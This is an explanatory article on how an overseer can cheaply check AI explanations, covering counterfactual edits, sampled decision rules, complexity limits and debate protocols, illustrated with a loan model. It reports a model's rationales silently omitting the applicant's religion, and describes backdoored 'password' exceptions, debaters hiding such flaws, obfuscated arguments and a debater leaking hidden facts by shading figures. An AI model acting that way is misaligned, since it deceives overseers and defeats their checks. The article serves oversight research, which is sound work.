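# AI Explanations That an Overseer Can Check Cheaply

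## Explanation formats and the cost of checking them

AI systems can attach an explanation to almost any answer they give. A language model can give a reason in prose, point to a source, or suggest a change to the question that would have led it to a different answer, and some systems can produce a formal proof. These explanations matter most to an overseer, the person or weaker model that must decide whether to accept a stronger model's answer and often could not have worked it out alone. An explanation helps if it lets the overseer carry out a check that takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. A check here means a procedure whose result counts for or against the explanation.

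### A rejected loan in five formats

Take a bank that uses a language model to approve or reject loan applications. Each application is a form of 20 yes/no facts, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible forms. One applicant's form shows a missed payment in the past year, no collateral (property the bank could seize if the borrower stopped paying) and a steady job, along with 17 other facts. The model rejects it. The bank also has a written lending policy, and clause 12 forbids loans without collateral to anyone who missed a payment in the past year. The model could explain the rejection in any of these ways:

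| Format | The explanation | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | "With collateral, the model would have approved this application." | Changes the collateral fact from no to yes, runs the model again and looks for an approval |
| Decision rule | "The model rejects everyone who missed a payment in the past year and offers no collateral." | Draws other forms that meet both conditions, runs the model on each and looks for an approval |
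| Cited evidence | "Page 3 of the credit report records a missed payment in March." | Opens the report at page 3 and reads it |
| Proof | A formal derivation of "reject" from clause 12 and the facts on the form | Runs a proof checker, then compares the formal version of clause 12 with its wording |
| Free-form rationale | "The job is steady, but the recent credit history leaves too much doubt about repayment." | Has no set procedure, and can only pick out claims to test in one of the other ways |

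One run is often enough to show whether the edit is valid, meaning that it changes the answer. The edit is also minimal if no smaller edit would change the answer. A valid edit to a single fact is always minimal, because the only smaller edit is no edit. To check that an edit to three facts is minimal, the overseer would have to try all 20 single changes and all 190 pairs, 210 runs in total. The decision rule fixes two facts and leaves 18 open, so it covers 262,144 forms, and one approval among them refutes it.

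The proof needs a policy that someone can reason from, and real policies are messy. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, used the corporate lending principles of Erste Bank in Austria, which have 50 pages and 90 numbered paragraphs and refer to 38 other documents. In each of five runs, a language model went through every paragraph and extracted 34 to 36 rules about the content of an application. Many of the other paragraphs define terms or govern the bank's own procedures. The principles also list 16 exceptions, which are departures from a rule that the bank may permit if the account manager documents them. Under a policy like that, a proof that clause 12 requires rejection would also have to show that no exception applies.

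The free-form rationale gives the overseer the least to check. "Too much doubt" doesn't specify a threshold, and no document could show it to be false. The overseer can check whether the job is steady, but that wasn't the reason for the rejection.

### Checking the answer and checking the account

Answer-checking tests whether the answer is right by some standard outside the model, such as the bank's policy. Account-checking is a separate test of whether the explanation states why the model gave that answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

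The proof from clause 12 checks only the answer. If it passes, the policy requires this rejection, even if the model actually turned the applicant down over a surname. A valid edit shows that collateral makes the difference to the model's decision on this form, whether or not the bank's policy treats collateral as relevant. The page of the credit report, like the proof, helps check the answer but not how the model reached it. It confirms the missed payment whether or not the model gave that payment any weight. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer, and that the explanation likely to mislead is a convincing one that leaves out what drove the answer.

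*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven language models on pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, the difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Both rationales discussed the same ratio of debt to income. The rejection treated it as an insurmountable concern, while the approval treated it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither mentioned religion, so an overseer who read only one of them would have found a sensible argument about debt.

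The question an explanation should answer depends on who is asking. Credit law mostly requires an account of how the decision was made. The official commentary on the US rules for credit denials, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that a lender's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear. In Europe, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The dispute led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judges held that the customer should learn which personal data were used in the decision and how. They said one suitable way is to tell the customer how far different data would have changed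 the result, which is close to a counterfactual edit. Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough. Loan officers who have to make the final decision have a different need. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help such people only as far as they let them verify the answer.

A valid edit in account-checking shows how the model behaves, but the model may have produced it without any insight into its own workings. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) note in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that a model could pass the check by imitating human judgment well enough, both when it decides and when it edits. This limit matters little to an overseer who wants to know what the model will do with the next applicant, but more to someone who hopes to learn whether the model can report on itself. Madsen and colleagues also caution that an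 invalid edit is wrong about this application but is weak evidence about the model in general, because a different prompt might have produced a valid one.

### What counts as a re-run

Most checks of an AI's explanation depend on re-running the model. The re-run uses the same weights (the numbers set by training) in a fresh context, with either the original input or a changed one. If outputs vary, the checker takes repeated samples.

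The fresh context keeps the first conversation from influencing the test. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 rejects a résumé for a senior software job. When asked to edit the résumé so that the answer would be yes, it changes a biology degree to one in computer science. If the overseer submitted the edited résumé in the same chat, the model might answer yes only because the request for a yes was still in the context. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) count an edit as valid only if it changes the prediction in a new context window. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) use the same model to classify a text, edit it, and then classify the edited version.

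Using the same weights is easy when the model runs on the overseer's own computer, but harder when a provider hosts it. Providers change the weights, hidden instructions and safety filters behind a fixed name, often without notice, so a bank that re-runs an April decision in June may be testing a different system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tracked six OpenAI model names for two months using the configuration code that the company returns with each answer. In 69,600 observations, no name stayed stable enough to identify a system, even if it included a date. An overseer can test for some changes from outside, and *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one such audit, which checks whether a provider is quietly sending some requests to another model. It takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor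 (GPU). When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. That is decent for the price, but the audit would still miss many substitutions.

Repeated samples are needed even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model pick the most probable next word every time, because outputs still vary. A GPU handles several users' requests at once, and the mix of requests affects the order of its arithmetic, which can change the result because of rounding. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. Software can remove the variation, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Users of a hosted model usually don't have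 this option.

The number of samples an overseer needs depends on how certain the model is. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the variation between runs in four small models and found it significant for words with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. So a rejection that the model gives with near certainty may need one run, and a borderline one needs many. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave a model the same income-prediction task in 50 wordings and found that its answers held steady except in a narrow band around the point where they switch. A minimal edit lands, by definition, just across that point, so the most informative edits need the most samples.

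When the model is run repeatedly, an edit's validity depends on how much it changes the rate of a decision. If the model rejects the original form in 97 runs out of 100 and the edited form in 8, the edit is valid for practical purposes. Detecting smaller effects also takes many different inputs. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of an application only once, so the result from their pair with the sentence about religion, taken alone, could be due to chance. Their finding comes from 2,500 applications, across which the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

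A proof checker does not run the model. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes the two main kinds, solvers and proof assistants. A solver negates the claim and searches for a case that satisfies the negation. If none exists, the claim holds. For the loan, the solver would search for a way to approve this form without breaking the policy. A proof assistant such as Lean instead checks a finished derivation step by step. Either tool gives the same verdict regardless of how the model behaves at other times. Neither can confirm that the formula matches the policy's wording.

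In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small models to translate loan covenants, the financial conditions in a loan agreement, into formulas for a solver. The solver showed that 50 of the 397 formulas that gave the right answer on every test case still differed from the reference translations. In 47 of those 50, the difference arose because the formula applied a covenant before it took effect, and no test case covered those dates. The references were translations that two language models agreed on, with no expert involved, so the count of 50 still depends partly on trusting the models' reading of the English. The remaining kind of check, reading a source, doesn't require running the model or a checker, but it takes a person's time.

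### Units of cost and of informativeness

Verification cost is what a check uses in model runs, other computation (mostly solver or GPU time), oracle queries and human minutes. An oracle is a source of answers that the overseer can query but not inspect, such as a credit bureau's database or an experienced loan officer's judgment of whether a job counts as steady.

Model runs are the easiest to price. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043 on 3.9 million requests across hiring, lending and university admissions, and found 52 biases that the models did not mention, or about $97 for each. Their 2.3 million runs on edited inputs cost about 0.15 cents apiece. At that price, the bank could run its model on all 1,048,576 possible forms for around $1,600 and would never need a decision rule. Ten more yes/no facts on the form would raise the bill to about $1.6 million. Real applications contain free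 text, so there is no such limit on the number of possible applications, and it matters how much an overseer can establish from a few runs.

Checking explanations can take more expert time than is available. Voboril's prototype applied 36 rules to 11 real applications and produced 396 verdicts, each with a justification drawn from the application. It caught 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about and flagged others that the bank had missed. But sorting all its findings into true and false alarms would have taken too much expert effort, so Voboril reviewed only selected ones with a specialist.

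Informativeness, what a passed check tells the overseer about the answer or about the model's behaviour on other inputs, also has several units:

- Inputs covered. The edit concerns one other form, the rule 262,144. The count can flatter a rule, since many of those forms may describe nobody who would ever apply.
- Gain in prediction. If an observer guesses the model's decisions on new forms correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is 12 points.
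- Tightness of a guaranteed bound. If 300 random forms that meet the rule's conditions all lead to rejection, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the rule fails on no more than about 1% of the forms it covers.
- Errors caught. Hall and Eiers used their formulas to check seven language models' answers about covenants. The formulas flagged between 95.6% and 99.7% of the wrong answers, along with about 5% of the right ones.

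These measures of cost and informativeness can't all be converted to a common unit. Money comes close for cost, since a bank can price both a thousand runs and an hour of an analyst's time, but the price depends on who is paying. A rejected applicant with no access to the model cannot buy a re-run at all, but may be able to read the credit report for free. Informativeness is harder to compare because each unit applies to a different question. A thousand valid edits would not show that the policy requires the rejection, and a flawless proof that it does would not let the overseer predict the model's next decision. Even within one unit, an explanation can pass its check and provide little information. For example, an edit that flips all 20 facts may be valid, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Formats can be compared once the overseer has fixed the question and the budget,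 for example by measuring how many wrong rejections an analyst can catch in an hour with each one.

The kinds of evidence differ in a similar way. Complexity theory can give the worst-case number of runs or queries a check needs for any model, but not how often a particular model's edits are valid. Experiments that re-run models can measure how often the edits are valid. They can also measure how often a rule holds, but not whether a given rejection was right. Studies with weaker models or people as checkers count errors caught and time spent, usually on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. In everyday use nobody knows the answers in advance, but only everyday use can show whether overseers carry out the checks.

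## What a few runs of the model can establish

A re-run shows the model's output for one input. If the model is deterministic, one re-run with collateral added is enough to establish whether collateral would have turned the rejected loan application into an approval. The decision rule about missed payments and collateral covers every form that meets its two conditions. A single approval of such a form refutes the rule, but a rejection only rules out that form as an exception.

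In logic, a claim that some case exists is existential, and a claim about all cases is universal. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define two much-studied types of explanation in these terms. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the answer for all values of the other facts, which makes it a decision rule drawn from one case. A contrastive reason is a set of facts that some change to would alter the answer. A counterfactual edit specifies that change, so the overseer doesn't have to search for it.

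### Universal claims inside an edit

An edit is harder to check if it is claimed to be the smallest one that would change the decision. Suppose the explanation is that collateral, a guarantor and a longer work history would together have led to an approval. On the 20-fact form, checking that this is the smallest edit means ruling out 210 edits to one or two facts. For a five-fact edit, there are 6,195 smaller edits to rule out, and for a three-fact edit on a form with 1,000 facts, there are 500,500.

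A weaker standard takes far fewer runs to check. Bassan and colleagues distinguish an explanation with the fewest possible facts from one that merely contains no superfluous facts. To check that the three-fact edit meets the weaker standard, the overseer tries its three facts singly and in pairs, which takes six runs however many other facts are on the form. But these runs don't show whether changing a single fact outside the three, such as by closing a credit card, would also have worked, and the applicant might care a lot about that.

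Everyday wording can also hide a universal claim. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes "if it were the case that E" from "if it were not the case that E". Suppose a loan form lists 50 occupations and the explanation is "With another occupation, the applicant would have got the loan." Checking this takes one run of the model if it means one particular occupation, but 49 if it means every other occupation. The two readings are the same for yes/no facts, which have only one other value.

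### 299 runs without an approval

Running the model on all 262,144 forms that the decision rule covers would cost about $393 at 0.15 cents a run. An overseer who can't afford that, or whose form has many more facts, can instead run the model on a random sample of the forms the rule covers.

Suppose the rule fails on a share ε of these forms. One random run misses the failures with probability 1 − ε, and n independent runs all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^n. The overseer chooses a tolerable risk δ of missing them and makes n large enough that

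(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the overseer needs 299 runs. If all of them end in rejection, the overseer has 95% confidence that the rule fails on under 1% of the forms. This confidence describes the procedure, which would pass a rule that fails on 1% or more of the forms at most one time in 20. The test costs about 45 cents and would cost the same for a form with 1,000 facts, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of possible forms.

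Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than tightening the bound on the failure rate. If the runs are independent and none fails, 299 are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 688 runs, while showing that the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995.

The test is very unlikely to find a lone exception. If the model approves exactly one of the 262,144 forms, 299 random runs have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take 249,037 different forms, which is nearly all of them. If the overseer knows nothing else about the model, choosing the forms more cleverly can't give certainty, because the exception could be any form not yet tried. An opponent who knows the exception could point it out, which is one motivation for debate. A lone exception may be a harmless quirk that no applicant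 ever triggers, but someone could also have trained the model to approve one odd combination of facts, intending to use it as a password.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution the overseer sampled. Suppose the rule fails whenever ten ordinary facts are all true, for example that the applicant is an adult and has a bank account. If the overseer fills in the open facts by coin flips, only one form in 1,024 has all ten, and the rule will pass the 299-run test about 75% of the time. But nearly all real applicants might have all ten, and then the rule would almost always be wrong. Sampling from past applications avoids this problem if enough of them meet the rule's conditions.

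The overseer also needs to choose the rule before drawing the sample. If a model proposes 20 rules that each fail on 1% of forms, and the overseer tests each with 299 fresh runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 597 runs per rule.

Once a few approvals turn up, the overseer knows that "always" is false and may want to know how often the rule fails. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives a bound that holds for any yes/no function. With ln(2/γ) / (2t²) random runs, the overseer can estimate a rate to within t, with a risk of at most γ that the error is larger. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is 18,445 runs, or about $28. The overseer will often need such an estimate when the model's output varies on the same form. If the model rejects each of these forms 97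 times out of 100, 299 runs will produce about nine approvals, even though no form is a real exception.

### Certainty about neural networks

An overseer who wants to know whether a claim about a model always holds could try reading the model instead of running it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard this is for three types of model when the checker has full access to the model.

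A perceptron works like a points system, adding up a weight for each fact and comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose an approval takes ten points, an applicant with a missed payment and no collateral starts from zero, and the other 18 facts can add at most nine. Then one sum proves the rule that such applicants are never approved, for all 262,144 possible forms.

A free binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes/no questions in which no question appears twice on the same path. Decision trees are a special case. To test the rule, the overseer deletes the branches that contradict its two conditions and checks whether every ending still reachable is a rejection. For both models, this takes time proportional to the model's size.

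Barceló and colleagues proved that checking a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are basic neural networks that pass weighted sums through several layers. A yes/no question belongs to co-NP if every "no" has short evidence that anyone can check quickly. Here the evidence is a counterexample, such as one approved form. As far as anyone knows, a "yes" doesn't always have such evidence. "Complete" means the question is at least as hard as every other question in co-NP. A fast method that worked for all networks would therefore give a fast method for every question in co-NP and prove that P = NP, which most researchers believe is false.

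The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for every assignment of true and false to its variables. "A or not A" is a simple example. This problem is already known to be co-NP-complete. The proof translates any formula into a network, piece by piece. Each inner unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes 1 − x acts as "not x". A unit that computes x + y − 1 acts as "x and y", because the sum is positive only when both are 1. "Or" can be built from these two. The finished network gives the same answers as the formula and isn't much larger.

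The rule "the network always answers yes" has no conditions, and it holds exactly when the formula is a tautology. So anyone who could quickly check rules for every network could also quickly recognise every tautology.

Barceló and colleagues also studied three related questions:

| Question | Points system | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this rule always hold? | Fast | Fast | co-NP-complete |
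| Does an edit to at most k facts change the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer of this applicant's facts guarantee the answer? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the forms that a rule covers get an approval? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

NP is the reverse of co-NP, in that every "yes" has evidence that is quick to check, such as the edit itself. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ and #P are harder still. The decision diagram is the encouraging case for an overseer because finding its shortest rule can be very hard, but checking a rule that someone else found is fast. A weak checker therefore gains a lot from a strong searcher. For the points system, one sum shows whether a rule has any exceptions, but no fast method is known for counting them exactly. Random runs would still give the share of exceptions to within a percentage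 point for about $28.

Amgoud and Cooper did a similar analysis for counterfactual explanations of models that are known logical formulas over yes/no facts. Confirming that an edit changes the answer takes time proportional to the number of facts. Confirming that it is the smallest such edit, or the closest by some measure of distance, is co-NP-complete. Confirming that certain new values would change the answer whatever the other facts were is also co-NP-complete. Confirming the "any other occupation" reading becomes co-NP-complete too once facts can have more than two values.

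In one of their results, finding an explanation is easier than checking one, the reverse of the usual pattern. Here an explanation is a set of new values for some of the facts on the form that guarantees a different answer whatever the remaining facts are. If any such set exists, flipping every fact also works, so the overseer can run the model once on the fully flipped form and either get an explanation or learn that none exists. But an explanation that changes every fact tells an applicant almost nothing.

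A rule can be harder to guarantee when it has to hold only for realistic inputs. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Finding a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer, with no superfluous pixels, is fast if the guarantee covers every possible image, but NP-hard if it covers only realistic digits. In the second case, another model has to decide which images are realistic, and that model may be far more complex than the tree.

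### Rules that hold almost always

Insisting on certainty can also make rules very long. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a points system with 1,000 yes/no facts, all true, and a threshold of 1,250. The first fact is worth 1,000 points and each of the others is worth one. A rule that guarantees the answer has to list the first fact and any 250 others. But if the other 999 facts are filled in at random, about half will be true, so the first fact alone gives the same answer with probability at least 0.999999. For most purposes the one-fact rule is the better explanation, and the overseer can test it with random runs.

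Finding short rules of this kind can be harder than checking them. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that it can be done efficiently for points systems if the person asking is flexible about the exact probability. They argue that a rejected loan applicant who asked for a 95% rule wouldn't mind one that holds for 94.9997% of similar applicants. For decision trees and neural networks, earlier results rule out a fast method even with this flexibility, under standard assumptions. So the search may be hard for a neural network, but the overseer can leave it to the model or its developer and still check the result with little computation.

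Bassan, Huang and Katz found that the difficulty depends on whether the explanation covers one prediction or the model's average behaviour. For one prediction, adding a true fact can lower the explanation's score. A model might reject 90% of people who missed a payment, but only 80% of those who missed a payment and have a steady job. A simple procedure that drops facts one at a time can then stop too early, because dropping two facts together might work even when dropping either one alone doesn't. When the score is averaged over all inputs, an extra fact never lowers it, so the simple procedure ends with a set that has no superfluous facts. With a fixed dataset to average over, the procedure runs in polynomial time for any model that itself runs quickly, including a neural network. The single-prediction version stays NP-hard for neural networks even with a fixed dataset. The result therefore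 helps an auditor who wants to know which facts generally determine the model's decisions, but not an applicant who wants to know about one rejection.

A weaker claim can also be checked with a single run. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) describe "baseline" sufficient reasons, which need to preserve the model's answer only when the other facts take one fixed set of values. In a text, this could mean replacing the other words with a blank marker. They trained networks to pick out such a reason along with each answer. During training, a second run kept the chosen features and replaced the rest, and the network was penalized if its answer changed or the set of chosen features was large. Passing the single-run check shows little about whether the answer would hold if the other facts took different values. An input with most of its facts blanked out may also be unlike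 anything in the model's training data.

### Typical models and the overseer's access

If the usual assumptions hold, worst-case hardness means that no method is fast for every network and every rule, but a particular network may still be easy to check. The proof relies on networks that encode logical formulas, and a network trained on loan applications may be much more regular. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that their hardness results don't directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods. *XAudit* (2022), a study of how explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs, offers some evidence that typical cases are easier. Its worst-case numbers were pessimistic, but its experiments needed significantly fewer queries on average. The lower average is reassuring about accidental exceptions,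 but much less so about a model that someone built to hide one.

The overseer's access matters as much as the type of model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees decisions and explanations for a random sample of people but cannot choose the inputs. A group of rejected applicants who pool their letters would be in a similar position. The sample this auditor needs is inversely proportional to the share of people that each explanation covers. If each condition in a rule held for half of applicants, independently of the others, the rule with two conditions would cover a quarter of applicants, and it would take about 1,200 of them to find 299 who match. A rule with ten conditions would take about 306,000. The problem can get far worse with many features. In one example with d features, any explanation that approximates the model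 by a straight boundary near a certain point either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers a share of at most 3^(1−d). For 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access, for example to the model's parameters. For a single decision rule, choosing the inputs already helps a lot, because the overseer can fill in forms that meet all ten conditions and again needs only 299 runs. With access to the weights, the overseer may also be able to rule out a lone exception without trying every form. This takes little computation for a points system or a decision diagram, but for a neural network the search may grow exponentially in the worst case.

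An overseer can sometimes use knowledge of the model's structure instead of its weights. Suppose the bank designed its model so that each fact can count in only one known direction. Then the overseer can fill in a form that meets the rule's two conditions, set the other 18 facts to their most favourable values, and run the model once. If the model rejects that form, it will also reject the other 262,143 forms that meet the conditions. But a few runs can't establish that each fact counts in only one direction, because that is itself a universal claim. That assurance has to come from how the bank built the model.

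## Debate and interactive proofs in theory

An overseer who tries forms at random may need nearly as many runs as there are forms to find a lone exception to a decision rule, but only one run to check a form that someone else has identified as the exception. Debate uses this difference by having two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, here the overseer. One model defends the rule, the other looks for a form that breaks it, and the judge tests only the form that the second model names.

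Debate is a kind of interactive proof, which complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s. A strong prover argues for a claim, and a weak verifier asks questions and then accepts or rejects it. The procedure is complete if the verifier usually accepts true claims that the prover argues honestly, and sound if the verifier rarely accepts false claims. The claim can be about the right answer, such as "the policy requires this rejection", or about the model's behaviour, such as "the model rejects everyone who meets these two conditions".

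### Narrowing a dispute to one step

With a few more moves, the judge can settle harder claims. Suppose the defender says that a missed payment and a lack of collateral together guarantee a rejection, but that neither does so alone. The opponent can name a form with both facts that the model approves. Or the opponent can say that the missed payment is enough by itself, and the defender must then name a form with a missed payment that the model approves. Either way, the judge runs the model once. Without the debaters, checking the claim could take hundreds of thousands of runs.

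In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method and proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE includes everything in NP and co-NP, as well as the harder questions about neural networks, such as whether a short rule exists and whether a rule has more than 500 exceptions.

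*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the proof. Suppose a computation uses little memory but takes 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. The defender states what the memory contains at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and the opponent picks a half that does. The defender then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and the opponent chooses again. After 40 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks whether it follows the rules.

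The judge in the 2018 theorem may have to read the entire debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little of it the judge needs to read. In their method, called cross-examination, one debater (Alice) writes out every intermediate value of a computation, which is expressed as a circuit of simple two-input logic gates. The other debater (Bob) points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's number, output and two inputs. In a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the number takes 20 bits and the output and inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

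Alice can also write out everything the judge would have computed after reading a full debate, and Bob then points to one mistake in it. This lets the judge settle every question that debate can settle, while reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The number can't be much lower, because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible outcomes. Letting the judge choose bits at random barely reduces the number needed.

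The paper gives around 20 queries for any problem with an input of a million bits. This is a best case, since it is close to the logarithm of a million. If the judge's original procedure takes a circuit of a trillion gates, cross-examination takes 43 queries, which is still very few. However, each query reads only one bit, while a person may need several minutes to decide whether a job counts as steady. The theorem also does not limit how much Alice has to write or how much either debater can compute.

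### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) accounts for the limits on what real models can compute. In its protocol, an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, and the judge needs much less. The computation may use an oracle, such as human judgment, which may give different answers to the same question at different times.

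*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the steps. At each point in the computation, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. The debaters jointly draw a random number, so neither controls it, and use it with Alice's probability to set the bit. Bob can stop the debate at any point and say her probability is wrong. The judge then consults the oracle many times about that one step and compares the average answer with Alice's probability. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

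The number of times the judge consults the oracle depends on how far small errors in the steps can shift the final result, not on the length of the computation. The constants in the proof are far from practical, though. Even if errors don't grow, the formula requires tens of millions of samples of the disputed step. Alice also has to write out the entire argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. To argue that a large piece of software works, for example, she has to document how and why every line does its job.

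These guarantees also need one debater to argue for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) doubts that this is realistic, and points out that the two models also need equal abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other. The hope that one will be truthful rests on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which may be true for some subjects but not others. If someone has built a password into the loan model, and neither debater knows it or both keep it secret, the opponent won't name an exception to the proposed rule and the judge will accept a false rule.

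Whether training produces a useful opponent depends partly on what the training rewards. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a proposer and a responder who debate over many rounds. A responder that tries to minimise its worst-case loss has no reason to prefer one strategy to another, because the proposer might be right in every round, and then the responder loses every round whatever it does. The alternative is to minimise regret, which is how much worse a debater does than it could have done in the same circumstances. In one example from the paper, switching the debaters from minimising worst-case loss to minimising regret reduces the number of wrong verdicts from many to few.

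### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Alice could avoid writing out everything by starting with a summary and expanding only the parts that Bob disputes. This is called recursive debate. One weakness, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, is that Bob may know an argument is wrong but be unable to say where.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and makes a subclaim about each, that it contains no factor. Bob knows from a fast test, which the judge can't follow, that the number isn't prime, so one of the subclaims must be false. But to find it he would have to narrow down the factors, and no publicly known method can do that for such a number in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he will almost certainly dispute a true subclaim and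 lose. Alice can make her argument without knowing which subclaim is false. The judge can't reject all arguments of this kind, because an honest Alice could make the same argument if the number were prime.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that obfuscation arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so it isn't only a theoretical worry. To address it, the paper changes Bob's role. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

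In the example, Bob can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Together, these estimates allow for a factor in one of the ranges, so they don't support Alice's conclusion. To win, she would have to name a range where his estimate is clearly wrong, but she knows no more about the ranges than he does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

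The method can also reject true claims. If the number really is prime, Bob can give the same 1,000 estimates. Each is now too low by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small an error for Alice to win on, so she loses even though she is right. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Some true claims may have no stable argument that Alice could find in time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety. They add that people should distrust an argument anyway if its steps rest on fuzzy human judgments and it depends on all of them being exactly right. That seems reasonable for an argument about whether a borrower is reliable, but less so for a mathematical proof, where every step matters and a proof checker can test them all.

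The theory is still changing. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. The corrected theorem protects the judge only on average over many questions, and only if Bob adapts his strategy to Alice's.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed both limitations with a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers in the field support it. If she says that two thirds do, but the majority is really against her, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she lists as supporting her. Bob can pick one of those at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching her. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a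 single false entry would overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this. It is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If an argument has d levels of subclaims and each has a sensitivity of at most ρ, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times, with one human judgment each time, catches a false claim 95% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would take 970,299 judgments at the bottom level. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of judgments must grow like ρ^d in any protocol that treats human judgment as a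 black box.

Holland and colleagues show that the transcript of a doubly-efficient debate can leak information even when the verdict is correct. The judge rules against Alice only if her stated probability is off by more than a set tolerance, so she can shade her figures within it, slightly upwards if some hidden fact is true and slightly downwards if it is false. No single figure is far enough off for Bob to win an objection, but the information leaked about the hidden fact can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a dispute over a loan, a debater might hint at the applicant's religion in this way. Holland and colleagues suggest that Bob should also check whether Alice's figures lean the same way over several rounds, which reduces the leak but gives the judge more work.

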